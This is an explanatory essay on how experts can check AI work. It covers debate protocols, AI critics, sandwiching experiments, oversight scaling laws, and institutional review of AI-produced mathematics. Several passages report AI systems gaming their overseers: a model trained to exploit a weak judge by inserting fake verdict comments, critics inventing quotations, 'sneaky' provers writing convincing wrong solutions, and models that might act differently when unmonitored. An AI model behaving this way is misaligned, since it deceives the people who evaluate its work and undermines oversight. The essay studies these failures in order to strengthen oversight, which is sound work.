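This assumes that mistakes are independent and that each one matters. A scientific conclusion may still hold despite a mistake if other evidence supports it, but a chain of reasoning usually has no such support. Lean can check 17 million lines because its error rate per step is close to zero.

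Length can also make it hard to learn from failure. The discussion of Wentworth's post describes a product that works only if all 100 people building it do their part correctly. If the product fails, a worker who made one component may not know whether they were to blame, and finding out could be a large project in itself.

Experts also have to deal with the number of outputs. Monperrus says that people can review one another's code because a programmer can't write 10,000 meaningful lines a day. AI can produce code faster than people can read it. He concludes that AI will have to do the reviewing too, which leaves the problem of whether people can trust the AI reviewer.

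### What would settle the question?

How well people can check an output depends largely on what could show that it is right or wrong.

| What settles the claim | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A proof | The Riemann Hypothesis is true | The formal statement may not match the intended one |
| A quick experiment | Compound K reaches the retina | The experiment may measure the wrong thing |
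| A slow outcome | K delays blindness by ten years | People may have to act before the result arrives |
| Nothing agreed | A new theorem is important | Experts may disagree about what would count as being right |

One output can contain some claims that are easy to check and others that are hard. According to *LLM verification* (2025), it takes little effort to check whether a program passes a specific test, but a lot to check whether it does everything its specification requires. The AI researcher Jason Wei says in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a website like Instagram takes engineers years to build, while anyone can quickly see whether it works. A user can quickly see whether photos load, but not whether the site keeps private messages secure.

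Some claims can only be settled by time, which is easy to overlook because a bad idea may look good for years. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post lists zeppelins, supersonic passenger aircraft and hydrogenated vegetable oil as examples of technologies that seemed promising until people had put huge effort into developing them. Some of the problems took decades to emerge.

Christiano's optimism about checking answers fits claims that a proof or a quick experiment can settle. The hidden flaws Wentworth describes are more common where outcomes take a long time to appear or nobody knows what to measure. Yudkowsky is most concerned about an outcome that would settle whether an answer was right but kill everyone who could learn from it.

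### Can people check AI's work on AI safety?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and it includes questions of every kind in the table. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026), AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI can improve itself. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says the companies fear that humanity will otherwise get "left in the dust".

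In his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, thinks there is a real chance of doing so but many ways to fail. He sees evaluating the AI's work as a central difficulty. He is fairly optimistic about empirical alignment research, because experiments can expose mistakes. If AI can automate other experimental sciences, he expects it can automate this one too.

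Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual research, which he defines by how people can evaluate it, not by the kind of thinking that produces it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because others could test it. Some questions about future AI are closer to philosophy or forecasting, where evaluation is harder and people have a worse record. For these, he also considers judging the process behind an answer, for example by studying how the AI behaves on other tasks.

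*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shows how well AI can do when success is measurable. The paper covers ten known failures of AI models, including deception, flattery of the user and invented claims. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to retrain a small model. Each attempt could use one powerful chip for about 30 minutes, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

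The agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five safety tests at once. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

For example, a method that raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9 closed 75% of the gap. The researchers combined the test results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that made no progress on one test therefore scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

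For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the methods reduced nearly all the failures in longer simulated conversations. Training against only one test, rather than several, didn't produce improvements that carried over.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours and submitted 30 ideas, which the team then carried out. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

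The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, and they supplied only about four ideas per failure. The agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150, so some of their lead may have been luck. But a company that wants a better method may not care whether the contest was fair, since AI can try 150 ideas much more cheaply than people can.

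The experiment is good evidence that AI can improve a model's behaviour on well-chosen tests. It can't show whether AI can do conceptual research, because people had already decided what counted as success. The agents didn't have to work out whether a model that passes today's deception tests would still be honest if it were far more capable and could detect that nobody was monitoring it. A better benchmark wouldn't fully solve this, because deciding whether a benchmark measures the real danger is partly a conceptual question.

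The same model did much worse on the more open-ended research questions set by Kirgis and colleagues, and the original researchers rejected both of its papers. Those questions were also empirical, so the difference between experimental and conceptual work can't fully explain the gap between the two studies. Chen's agents had a clear score that let them learn from each attempt, while Kirgis's agents also had to judge which experiments would answer the question.

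*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI could mislead people about safety even if it wasn't trying to. Alignment research includes many "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Errors in this work could go unnoticed and lead people to release a dangerous system. This is an argument, not an experimental result, so it doesn't show how often that would happen.

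People can reach a wrong overall conclusion from correct individual results. For example, if three safety tests each miss 10% of dangerous systems and their misses are unrelated, a dangerous system has a 0.1% chance of passing all three. If the tests all miss the same systems, perhaps those that can tell when they are being tested, the chance is 10%. Every report on a single test could be accurate, but a final safety estimate that wrongly assumed the misses were unrelated would be off by a factor of 100.

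Christiano accepts part of this concern. He thinks researchers can learn a lot about alignment from experiments but will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions. Companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures may not reveal the problem in time.

Conceptual work would still be hard to evaluate if researchers refused help from AI, because they would have to judge one another's arguments and could miss honest mistakes. But an AI's proposal is more likely than a person's to have been shaped by training that rewarded whatever reviewers found convincing, so a reviewer who is fairly good at judging colleagues may be much worse at judging AI.

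## Can other AI systems help experts judge?

The retina specialist could give the proposal about compound K to a second AI and ask it to find the proposal's weakest step. If the second AI replied that nobody has shown K can get from the blood into the eye, she would know what to ask a pharmacologist. If it replied with three plausible but mistaken objections, she might reject a good proposal. Either way, she must also judge the reply, so it helps only if it is easier to judge than the proposal.

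### Testing whether the help works

Researchers can't tell whether an AI helps people judge unless they know the right answers, but people most need help where nobody knows them. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then score the results. The non-experts stand in for today's experts, who may soon have to supervise systems that know more than they do.

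Bowman and colleagues ran the first such test in 2022, in a simplified form that used published answer keys instead of experts. One group of participants answered multiple-choice exam questions on specialist subjects. Another answered questions about a 5,000-word story that they had only five minutes to read. Both groups could chat with a language model that often made mistakes.

| Share of answers correct | Exam questions | Story questions |
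|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The participants did better than the model because they found ways to test it. Some asked about each possible answer separately and restarted the conversation each time, so that one reply couldn't influence the next. On the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up. They learned to trust the model's facts more than its long chains of reasoning.

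They also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which of these tricks worked. Nobody could give that feedback to people supervising a system that knows more than any expert. The results exclude one participant from each group who beat the model without help.

The model made people more confident as well as more accurate. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, and people went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. When the group's combined vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed, it was wrong about one time in five.

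### Asking an AI for criticism

An AI can also criticise an answer before a person judges it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues tested this on summaries of texts. People who saw a model's criticisms reported more flaws of every severity, in about the same time as people who didn't. Most of the flaws they reported drew on the model's criticisms, and they edited only 15.3% of the criticisms they used.

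They also gave the summaries lower ratings. Lower ratings are an improvement if the summaries were worse than they looked. But the largest increase was in minor flaws, and a long list of small, accurate complaints could lead someone to dismiss a good answer.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in AI-written code. Evaluators preferred its criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases, and it caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. Its main weakness was reporting bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

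Invented flaws do the most harm when nobody can check them. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a bug, and a critic finds 18 of them but also reports an imaginary bug in 20 of the 80 working programs. A reviewer who believes every report will reject 38 programs, 20 of which work, while one who can confirm each bug by running the program will reject only the 18 with real bugs. The retina specialist can't check the proposal about K by running it, so she is closer to the first reviewer.

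### How a debate works

If a criticism is itself hard to judge, another AI can criticise it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a game. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave more true and useful information, and developers train both systems to win.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where a person should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought about passports, but can easily assess the point once a debater raises it. The method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

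A debate can also settle an argument that is too long for the judge to read. Suppose Alice gives an argument with 1,024 steps, and Bob says its conclusion is wrong.

1. Alice states what she has established by step 512.
2. Bob says which half contains a mistake. Either the first 512 steps don't establish that claim, or the last 512 don't lead from it to the conclusion.
3. Alice states what she has established halfway through the disputed half, and they repeat the process.

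In an argument of 1,024 steps, the first round leaves 512 in dispute and the second leaves 256. After ten rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it. An argument of a million steps would take 20 rounds.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are really 172. She has to split her total, and might say that 97 of the primes are up to 512 and 76 are above it. The 97 is correct, so Bob disputes the 76, and Alice has to split that in turn. Whenever she splits a false total, at least one part must be false, so she eventually makes a false claim about whether a single number is prime. If her original total is right, she can split it truthfully every time, and Bob has no false claim to expose.

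Debate would let a judge settle much harder questions than she could by checking an answer on her own. Someone who can check a short proof can handle questions in NP. Irving and colleagues show that, if both debaters play perfectly, an equally limited judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Nobody could read through every possible game, but a novice can find the answer by counting the score after one game between perfect players.

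Real debaters aren't perfect, and the 2018 result allowed the honest debater an impossibly large amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents new rules under which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent who uses far more.

### When neither side can find the mistake

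The halving method fails if Bob doesn't know which part of the argument is wrong. For example, Alice claims that a number about 2,000 digits long is prime, when it is the product of two 1,000-digit primes. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of those claims is false. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, so he can't tell which claim is false, and Alice may not know either.

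Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In this example the judge could run the quick test herself, but a scientific argument may have no such test. If she sides with Alice whenever Bob can't find a mistake, she will accept false arguments, but if she sides with Bob, she will reject long arguments that are sound.

The same three researchers propose a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Bob gives each of Alice's claims a probability of being true, instead of having to find the mistake, and she has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. In the example, he could give every claim 99.9%, which fits his belief that about one in 1,000 is false. Alice has no good way to attack these estimates unless she can tell the false claim from the true ones, in which case Bob needs enough computing power to learn to do the same.

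The method must also let correct answers win, which requires the further assumption that an honest Alice can find an argument whose conclusion survives small doubts about its parts. Suppose the number really were prime. Bob could still give each claim a 99.9% chance of being true, and if the claims were independent, the chance that all 1,000 held would be only about 37%. A correct answer without a more robust argument might lose the debate, so a method meant to stop experts from accepting wrong answers could also lead them to dismiss some correct ones.

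### What the first experiments found

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories the judges weren't allowed to read. For each question, two AI debaters who had read the story argued for different answers. They could quote from it, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

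The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The AI argued for the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy.

| Share of answers correct | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
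|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive, for example by generating 16 versions of an argument and keeping the most convincing. More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Persuasion can therefore help a judge if an equally persuasive opponent can reply.

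The genuine quotations were essential because, as Khan and colleagues say, a debater could otherwise have invented a story in which its answer was right. The judges also lacked only information, so they could understand a sentence quoted from a story they couldn't read. But someone who doesn't understand a proof may get little from seeing one line of it.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate and consultancy with AI judges on nine sets of questions, including some on mathematics, logic and science. The judges did better with debate than with consultancy. But when the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate was little or no better than the judge answering alone. The weakest judge did worse with debate, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better, and a third model showed no clear difference.

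The team also studied cases where the AI chose which answer to defend. In consultancy, judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In debate, they were much better at noticing when it was wrong, but somewhat worse at accepting its answer when it was right.

That trade may not be worth making if the AI is usually right. On the text questions where judges saw the same material, the AI chose the correct answer 84% of the time. Suppose debate helped a judge reject five more of the 16 wrong answers in every 100, but also led her to reject five more of the 84 right ones. She would make as many mistakes as before. The trade would still be worth making if accepting a wrong answer could kill patients and rejecting a right one would only delay a trial.

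### Results from 2026

Newer experiments show more clearly when criticism helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle. A critic, which was free to agree, said whether the answer was right, and a weaker AI then judged the answer.

Debate improved on consultancy in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those three, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often. One judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had tended to reject correct answers when it saw them without any argument, and its biggest change was to accept more of them.

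In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critic. Among their correct verdicts, the share in which they had worked through the problem themselves fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that before relying on an AI critic, it would be useful to test whether it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can, and whether the judge checks its claims.

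Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further replies made no measurable difference. For judging a single answer, one independent criticism may therefore work as well as a full debate and take less effort.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. They balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

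Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among participants who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who read a consultancy. The debate group improved, but 57.6% is still poor for a choice between two answers. It means 53 of 92 people answered correctly, when guessing would give about 46. Part of the rise may also reflect the debate group's low starting accuracy.

Combining several people's answers worked better. When Carro and colleagues held a vote that gave more weight to confident participants, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the question after the debate didn't help, so a committee might do better to vote before its discussion.

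Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. The team also formed panels of AI judges and instructed some of the judges to begin with false beliefs. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and switched from a wrong answer to a correct one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. A panel of identical judges could therefore dismiss a correct answer just because most of them began with the same mistake.

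### When developers train AI through debate

Developers could also use debates to decide which answers to reward in training. This matters because an AI trained to please a weak judge may learn to fool it, as Wen and colleagues tried to show with human evaluators. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge.

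Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that imitated the judge's verdict. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of the model's answers contained such comments. When the researchers trained the same model to act as a critic too, the judge stayed accurate for much longer.

| Training method | Best share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
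| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers used directly | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. More usefully, it kept performance near its peak, while performance without a critic rose and then fell. Developers without an answer key can't see that fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic earned a reward whenever the judge rejected an answer, even a correct one. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference. By the end of training it rarely conceded, and it sometimes complained about trivial ambiguities in the question. In early trials with no word limit, it won nearly every debate because the judge favoured long criticisms. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but also left less room to explain a subtle mistake.

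When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic began to invent quotations. Letting the original model reply made the judge more reliable again. This differs from what Elasky's team found, perhaps because a reply matters more when training has taught the critic to bluff. Training through debate can reduce false acceptance, but it also creates an incentive for the critic to get outputs dismissed, which designers have to counter.

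### Answers that are easier to check

An AI could also help experts by writing its own answers more clearly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. They rewarded the model for getting the smaller one to accept correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role, and wrong solutions when it played a "sneaky" role. The smaller model learned from both, so it became harder to fool.

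As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful version's solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky version's. The improvement could lead experts to dismiss fewer correct arguments, since they are less likely to give up on one they can follow. But clearer writing helps only if the expert has some reason beyond the writing itself to think the system is trying to be correct.

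### Learning from a weaker teacher

Debate, criticism and clearer answers are all ways to improve the expert's judgement. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues instead examined whether a strong model might learn to do a task correctly from imperfect judgements. They had a weak model label examples, trained a stronger model on those labels, and checked whether the stronger model outperformed the weak one. It might, because it may already be able to do the task and need only a rough indication of what people want.

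Whether this works depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Suppose an expert labels 1,000 arguments as sound or unsound and gets 200 wrong. If her mistakes are random, a strong model may still learn what soundness is, because the mistakes have no pattern for it to learn. If she accepts every well-written argument, the model can learn to look for good writing instead. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that training on human answers can remove only unsystematic errors.

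*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. The weak teacher has to be accurate, and its confidence has to match how often it is right. Too much training can make the strong model copy the teacher's mistakes.

If the method worked, it could reduce both false acceptance and dismissal. The model might recommend a trial of K after the retina specialist had rejected it. But she would then have to decide whether the model had detected something she missed or had learned to judge wrongly, and the method doesn't help her do that.

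### What happens as the gap grows

People might supervise very capable AI in stages, using a model they trust to check a slightly stronger one, then using that model to check the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often this would succeed by studying four games between stronger and weaker systems. It measures ability with Elo ratings, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 10 games in 11.

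| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| A wargame | 9.4% |

These rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger. Debate did best by a wide margin, but it still failed almost half the time, which makes it a weak safeguard. Smaller capability gaps between the overseer and the system it oversees should make each stage safer, but they also require more stages. If each stage worked 95% of the time and failures were independent, ten stages would all work only about 60% of the time.

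The estimates come from simple games and a model of how skill grows with general ability, so the exact figures may not apply to scientific review. The differences between the games matter more. Success at debate was about five times as likely as success at finding a backdoor, so anyone who says that AI can supervise AI needs to say which task they mean.

### When the judge lacks the concepts

A debate is supposed to end with a statement that the judge can assess. A debate about compound K might end with the question of whether anyone has measured the drug in the retina, which a heart specialist can understand even though she would never have thought to ask it. A debate about the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might end with one step about higher-rank automorphic forms. A judge who doesn't know what those are can't check the step, however many rounds of halving led to it.

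We can learn little about this situation from the experiments. The human judges in Khan's study hadn't read the story, and those in Carro's lacked background knowledge, but the debaters could explain the missing facts in plain words. The weakest judge in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues is closer to this situation. It gained nothing from debates, and the researchers thought it was probably too weak to make much use of them.

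Before a debate, an AI could teach the judge an unfamiliar concept, as grandmasters learned new ideas from AlphaZero's puzzles. But if the two debaters define the concept differently, a judge who is new to it may not be able to tell which definition is right. If the debaters are copies of the same model and share a misunderstanding, neither will point it out.

None of these experiments asked specialists to judge work that went beyond their own field, but a sandwiching test could. Researchers could collect drug proposals whose trials have finished but whose results aren't yet public, and give them to specialists who know only half of the science involved. Some specialists would judge alone, some with a single AI adviser and some after a debate. The researchers could then count how many failed drugs each group approved and how many successful ones it rejected.

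## What can institutions do to evaluate outputs better?

Journals, funders and hospitals have to judge AI outputs now, before anyone has run that experiment. They can change who reviews an output, what the reviewers know about it and how they check whether the reviewers were right. Most of these changes reduce one kind of error, but some make another kind more common.

### Giving unusual outputs a fair hearing

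A journal can hide who or what produced a piece of work if it fears reviewers will mark it down for coming from an AI. But the source is sometimes useful evidence, so an editor could ask for two scores, one before the reviewer learns the source and one after. If the score drops from 8 to 3 and the reviewer has found no new flaw, the editor can ask why. This takes little extra effort, but it works only if reviewers can't guess the source, and they could if the work were 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than one person could write.

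Who picks the graders also matters. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The contest's president confirmed DeepMind's score of 35 points out of 42 and said graders had found most of its solutions easy to follow, according to The Independent's *DeepMind and OpenAI just won gold* (2025). OpenAI, which hadn't officially entered, organised its own panel of three former medallists, who reportedly graded the solutions blind and had to agree unanimously, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. Critics objected that the company was in effect grading itself, and blind grading doesn't resolve that objection.

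Requiring all graders to agree before accepting a solution reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Suppose each of three graders accepts 10% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent. Together they will accept one wrong solution in 1,000 but reject 27% of correct ones. That may suit checking a claim to a gold medal, but it would be a bad way to look for promising drugs.

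Panels drawn from several fields can be less dismissive, because specialists tend to be harsher on proposals close to their own work, as Boudreau and colleagues found. A funder can compare the specialists' scores with outsiders' scores and ask what the specialists noticed. But a mixed panel can still miss steps that are outside every member's field, as the heart and retina specialists did with compound K. One easy remedy is to break the argument into separate claims and have each member mark the ones they can vouch for. Nobody would have marked the claim that K gets from the blood into the retina, so the panel would have known to call a pharmacologist.

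Institutions can review a random sample of rejected outputs to check whether the base rate of significant ones has risen, but a small sample leaves a lot of doubt. If a second reader finds nothing significant among 50 rejected proposals, as many as 6% of all the rejects could still be significant, because at that rate about one in 20 samples of that size would contain no significant proposals. For a funder that rejected 900 proposals, that could mean up to 54 missed opportunities. To bring the upper limit below 1%, the second reader would have to find nothing significant in a sample of about 300.

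The second reader may also share the first one's blind spots. Boudreau's reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones, so fresh readers might well have rejected the same proposals. A funder would learn more by paying to test a few rejected proposals in the laboratory. This is expensive, but it shows reviewers the outcomes of proposals they turned down, which they otherwise never see.

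### Catching outputs that are wrong

An institution can measure how often its reviewers accept wrong outputs by mixing some that it knows to be wrong into their ordinary work. Airports similarly add images of fake weapons to the scans that baggage screeners check. The institution should also mix in outputs it knows to be correct, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

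Mathematics has a good supply of flawed and valid proofs for testing reviewers. A sign error invalidated the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October, and proofs that Lean has checked are almost certainly valid. Real mistakes make better tests than planted ones, because planted ones may be easier to spot than the errors that survive an AI's training.

These tests measure a whole review process more precisely than they measure one person. If a reviewer accepts four of ten wrong items, her true rate of false acceptance could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. If 20 reviewers each accept four of ten wrong items, the institution can estimate the overall rate at 40%, plus or minus about seven percentage points. At half a day per item, reviewing ten wrong and ten correct items would take each reviewer two working weeks.

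Some of that time may improve later reviews if reviewers learn how they did. The programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied caught more silent defects after seeing their first scores, though perhaps partly because they had begun to suspect a trap. Reviewers also have reason to stay suspicious if their institution keeps planting wrong items.

Replication catches errors that no reader could find. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 proposals, of which ten are correct. If its test detects 80% of the correct proposals and wrongly passes 5% of the others, then on average 8 correct and 4.5 incorrect proposals will pass, so 64% of those that pass are correct. If a second laboratory repeats the test on these and keeps only the ones that pass again, the share rises to about 97%. This takes about a dozen more experiments and loses another one or two correct proposals.

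The calculation fails if both laboratories make the same mistake. Each might grind up a whole eye, find K in it and report that K reaches the retina, even though K never left the blood vessels. A second laboratory should therefore use a different method where it can.

Reviewers can also write down what they expect before they see a result. If the committee decides in advance how much K must reach the retina, it can't lower that threshold after a disappointing measurement. One of the researchers who reviewed AI-written papers for Kirgis and colleagues suspected that the agent had chosen its analysis after seeing the results, and a dated plan would have shown whether he was right. Reviewers should also record their own opinion before they read an AI's. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before making their own.

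Written predictions also help people avoid misreading results. Before the trial of K, the company could have written down that if the drug works by blocking the channel, patients whose blood pressure hardly falls should benefit as much as the rest. Checking those patients' results might have saved the company years of work on the wrong drug. Predictions take almost no effort to write, but they help only when there is a result to compare them with, and most proposals never reach that stage.

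### Helping people understand correct results

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a joint statement. They called the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians "severely misaligned", according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). They complained that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, identify the new methods or cite earlier work, as Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports. Readers may then misunderstand how a proof works or mistake old ideas for new ones.

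Ten days later, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it was working with an outside group of the same name (AGMAI). According to the announcement, OpenAI's internal model had by then resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, at a pace that surprised the company's own mathematicians. OpenAI had approached some of AGMAI's members about an external board, but they decided to form an independent group instead. Its nine members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

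OpenAI also limited the group's remit. NPR reported that the group could advise on how to review and publish results, but not on how fast the company should produce them. One member, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, acknowledged that AI companies could ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity. Hairer (2026) explained in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that mathematicians who refused to say how companies could do better would be in a weak position to complain. He had also signed the medallists' statement, which nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed by then. One reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that the companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they had cared about academic standards.

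The group published its advice on 29 September, after more than 600 mathematicians had answered a survey. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. If they carry on anyway and release proofs that nobody yet understands, it asks them to:

- search the literature and credit whoever first had each idea, even if the model found it independently
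- have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper with a friendly introduction
- publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
- formalise each proof as far as possible, or say clearly what remains
- explain how they chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve
- help pay for mathematicians to understand the results, with existing nonprofit institutions deciding who gets the money.

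Experts can use the number of failures to work out a base rate. Ten solutions are much more impressive if the model tried 12 problems than if it tried 4,000. The group also wants companies to deposit results in a repository that no AI company controls, where readers can see every later change.

OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later and followed only part of this advice. According to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, it set out procedures for revisions and citations. It also disclosed roughly how many problems the model had tried. But it used its own repository, and most of the papers were very hard to read. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, pointed out that OpenAI had also ignored the advisory group's opening request. AHM (2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and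 urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

Publishing a full paper lets outsiders find mistakes that they couldn't find from the press release alone, even when the paper is very hard to read. Scientific American reported that after OpenAI published an earlier paper of nearly 250 pages, experts found that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI's press release had said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade.

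A record of how people and AI produced a result can prevent some of these disputes. The Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt labelled every paragraph of one paper as written by a human or an AI and linked to the prompts and conversations. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* notes that this takes a lot of time and that the line between human and AI work isn't always clear, since a person writes the prompts and picks among the answers. Such a record can't show whether a model took an idea from its training data.

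Institutions should ask for readable papers and have them checked independently, however clear they are, because clear writing can also make a wrong proof more convincing.

### A result that outsiders could use

Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the Erdős conjecture that an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. The problem is to place *n* points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A square grid of a million points has just under two million such pairs. Erdős knew of slightly better arrangements, but conjectured that none was much better. Specifically, he thought that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs must be less than *n* raised to that exponent once *n* is large enough. A counterexample has to exceed *n* raised to some such exponent for arbitrarily large *n*.

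Outside mathematicians responded far more warmly to the disproof than they later did to the Navier–Stokes proof. Thomas Bloom put his name to a paper that verified it. Seven experts on formalisation, including Kevin Buzzard, later praised the disproof as an example of an AI company doing mathematics well. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) says that it contributed to understanding and that other mathematicians later built on it.

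The comparison suggests that respected outsiders can help a result a great deal by checking it under their own names. But the unit distance problem was also easier to handle, because it takes one sentence to state and OpenAI released only one result. The Navier–Stokes proof was 166 pages long and appeared during a dispute over credit, so outside review might have helped it much less.

### Holding back the Yang–Mills proof

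On 26 October OpenAI tried a different approach with another Millennium problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory. The theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. To solve the problem, mathematicians must prove that the theory exists, which roughly means its equations make sense without approximations, and that it has a "mass gap", which means it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved existence.

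The company published proofs of two other results the same day, but gave the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof to a "shepherding committee" of five physicists. Hindustan Times reported that they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What outsiders could read |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | OpenAI's model produced a written proof | Nothing |
| 26 October | OpenAI announced the result | The announcement |
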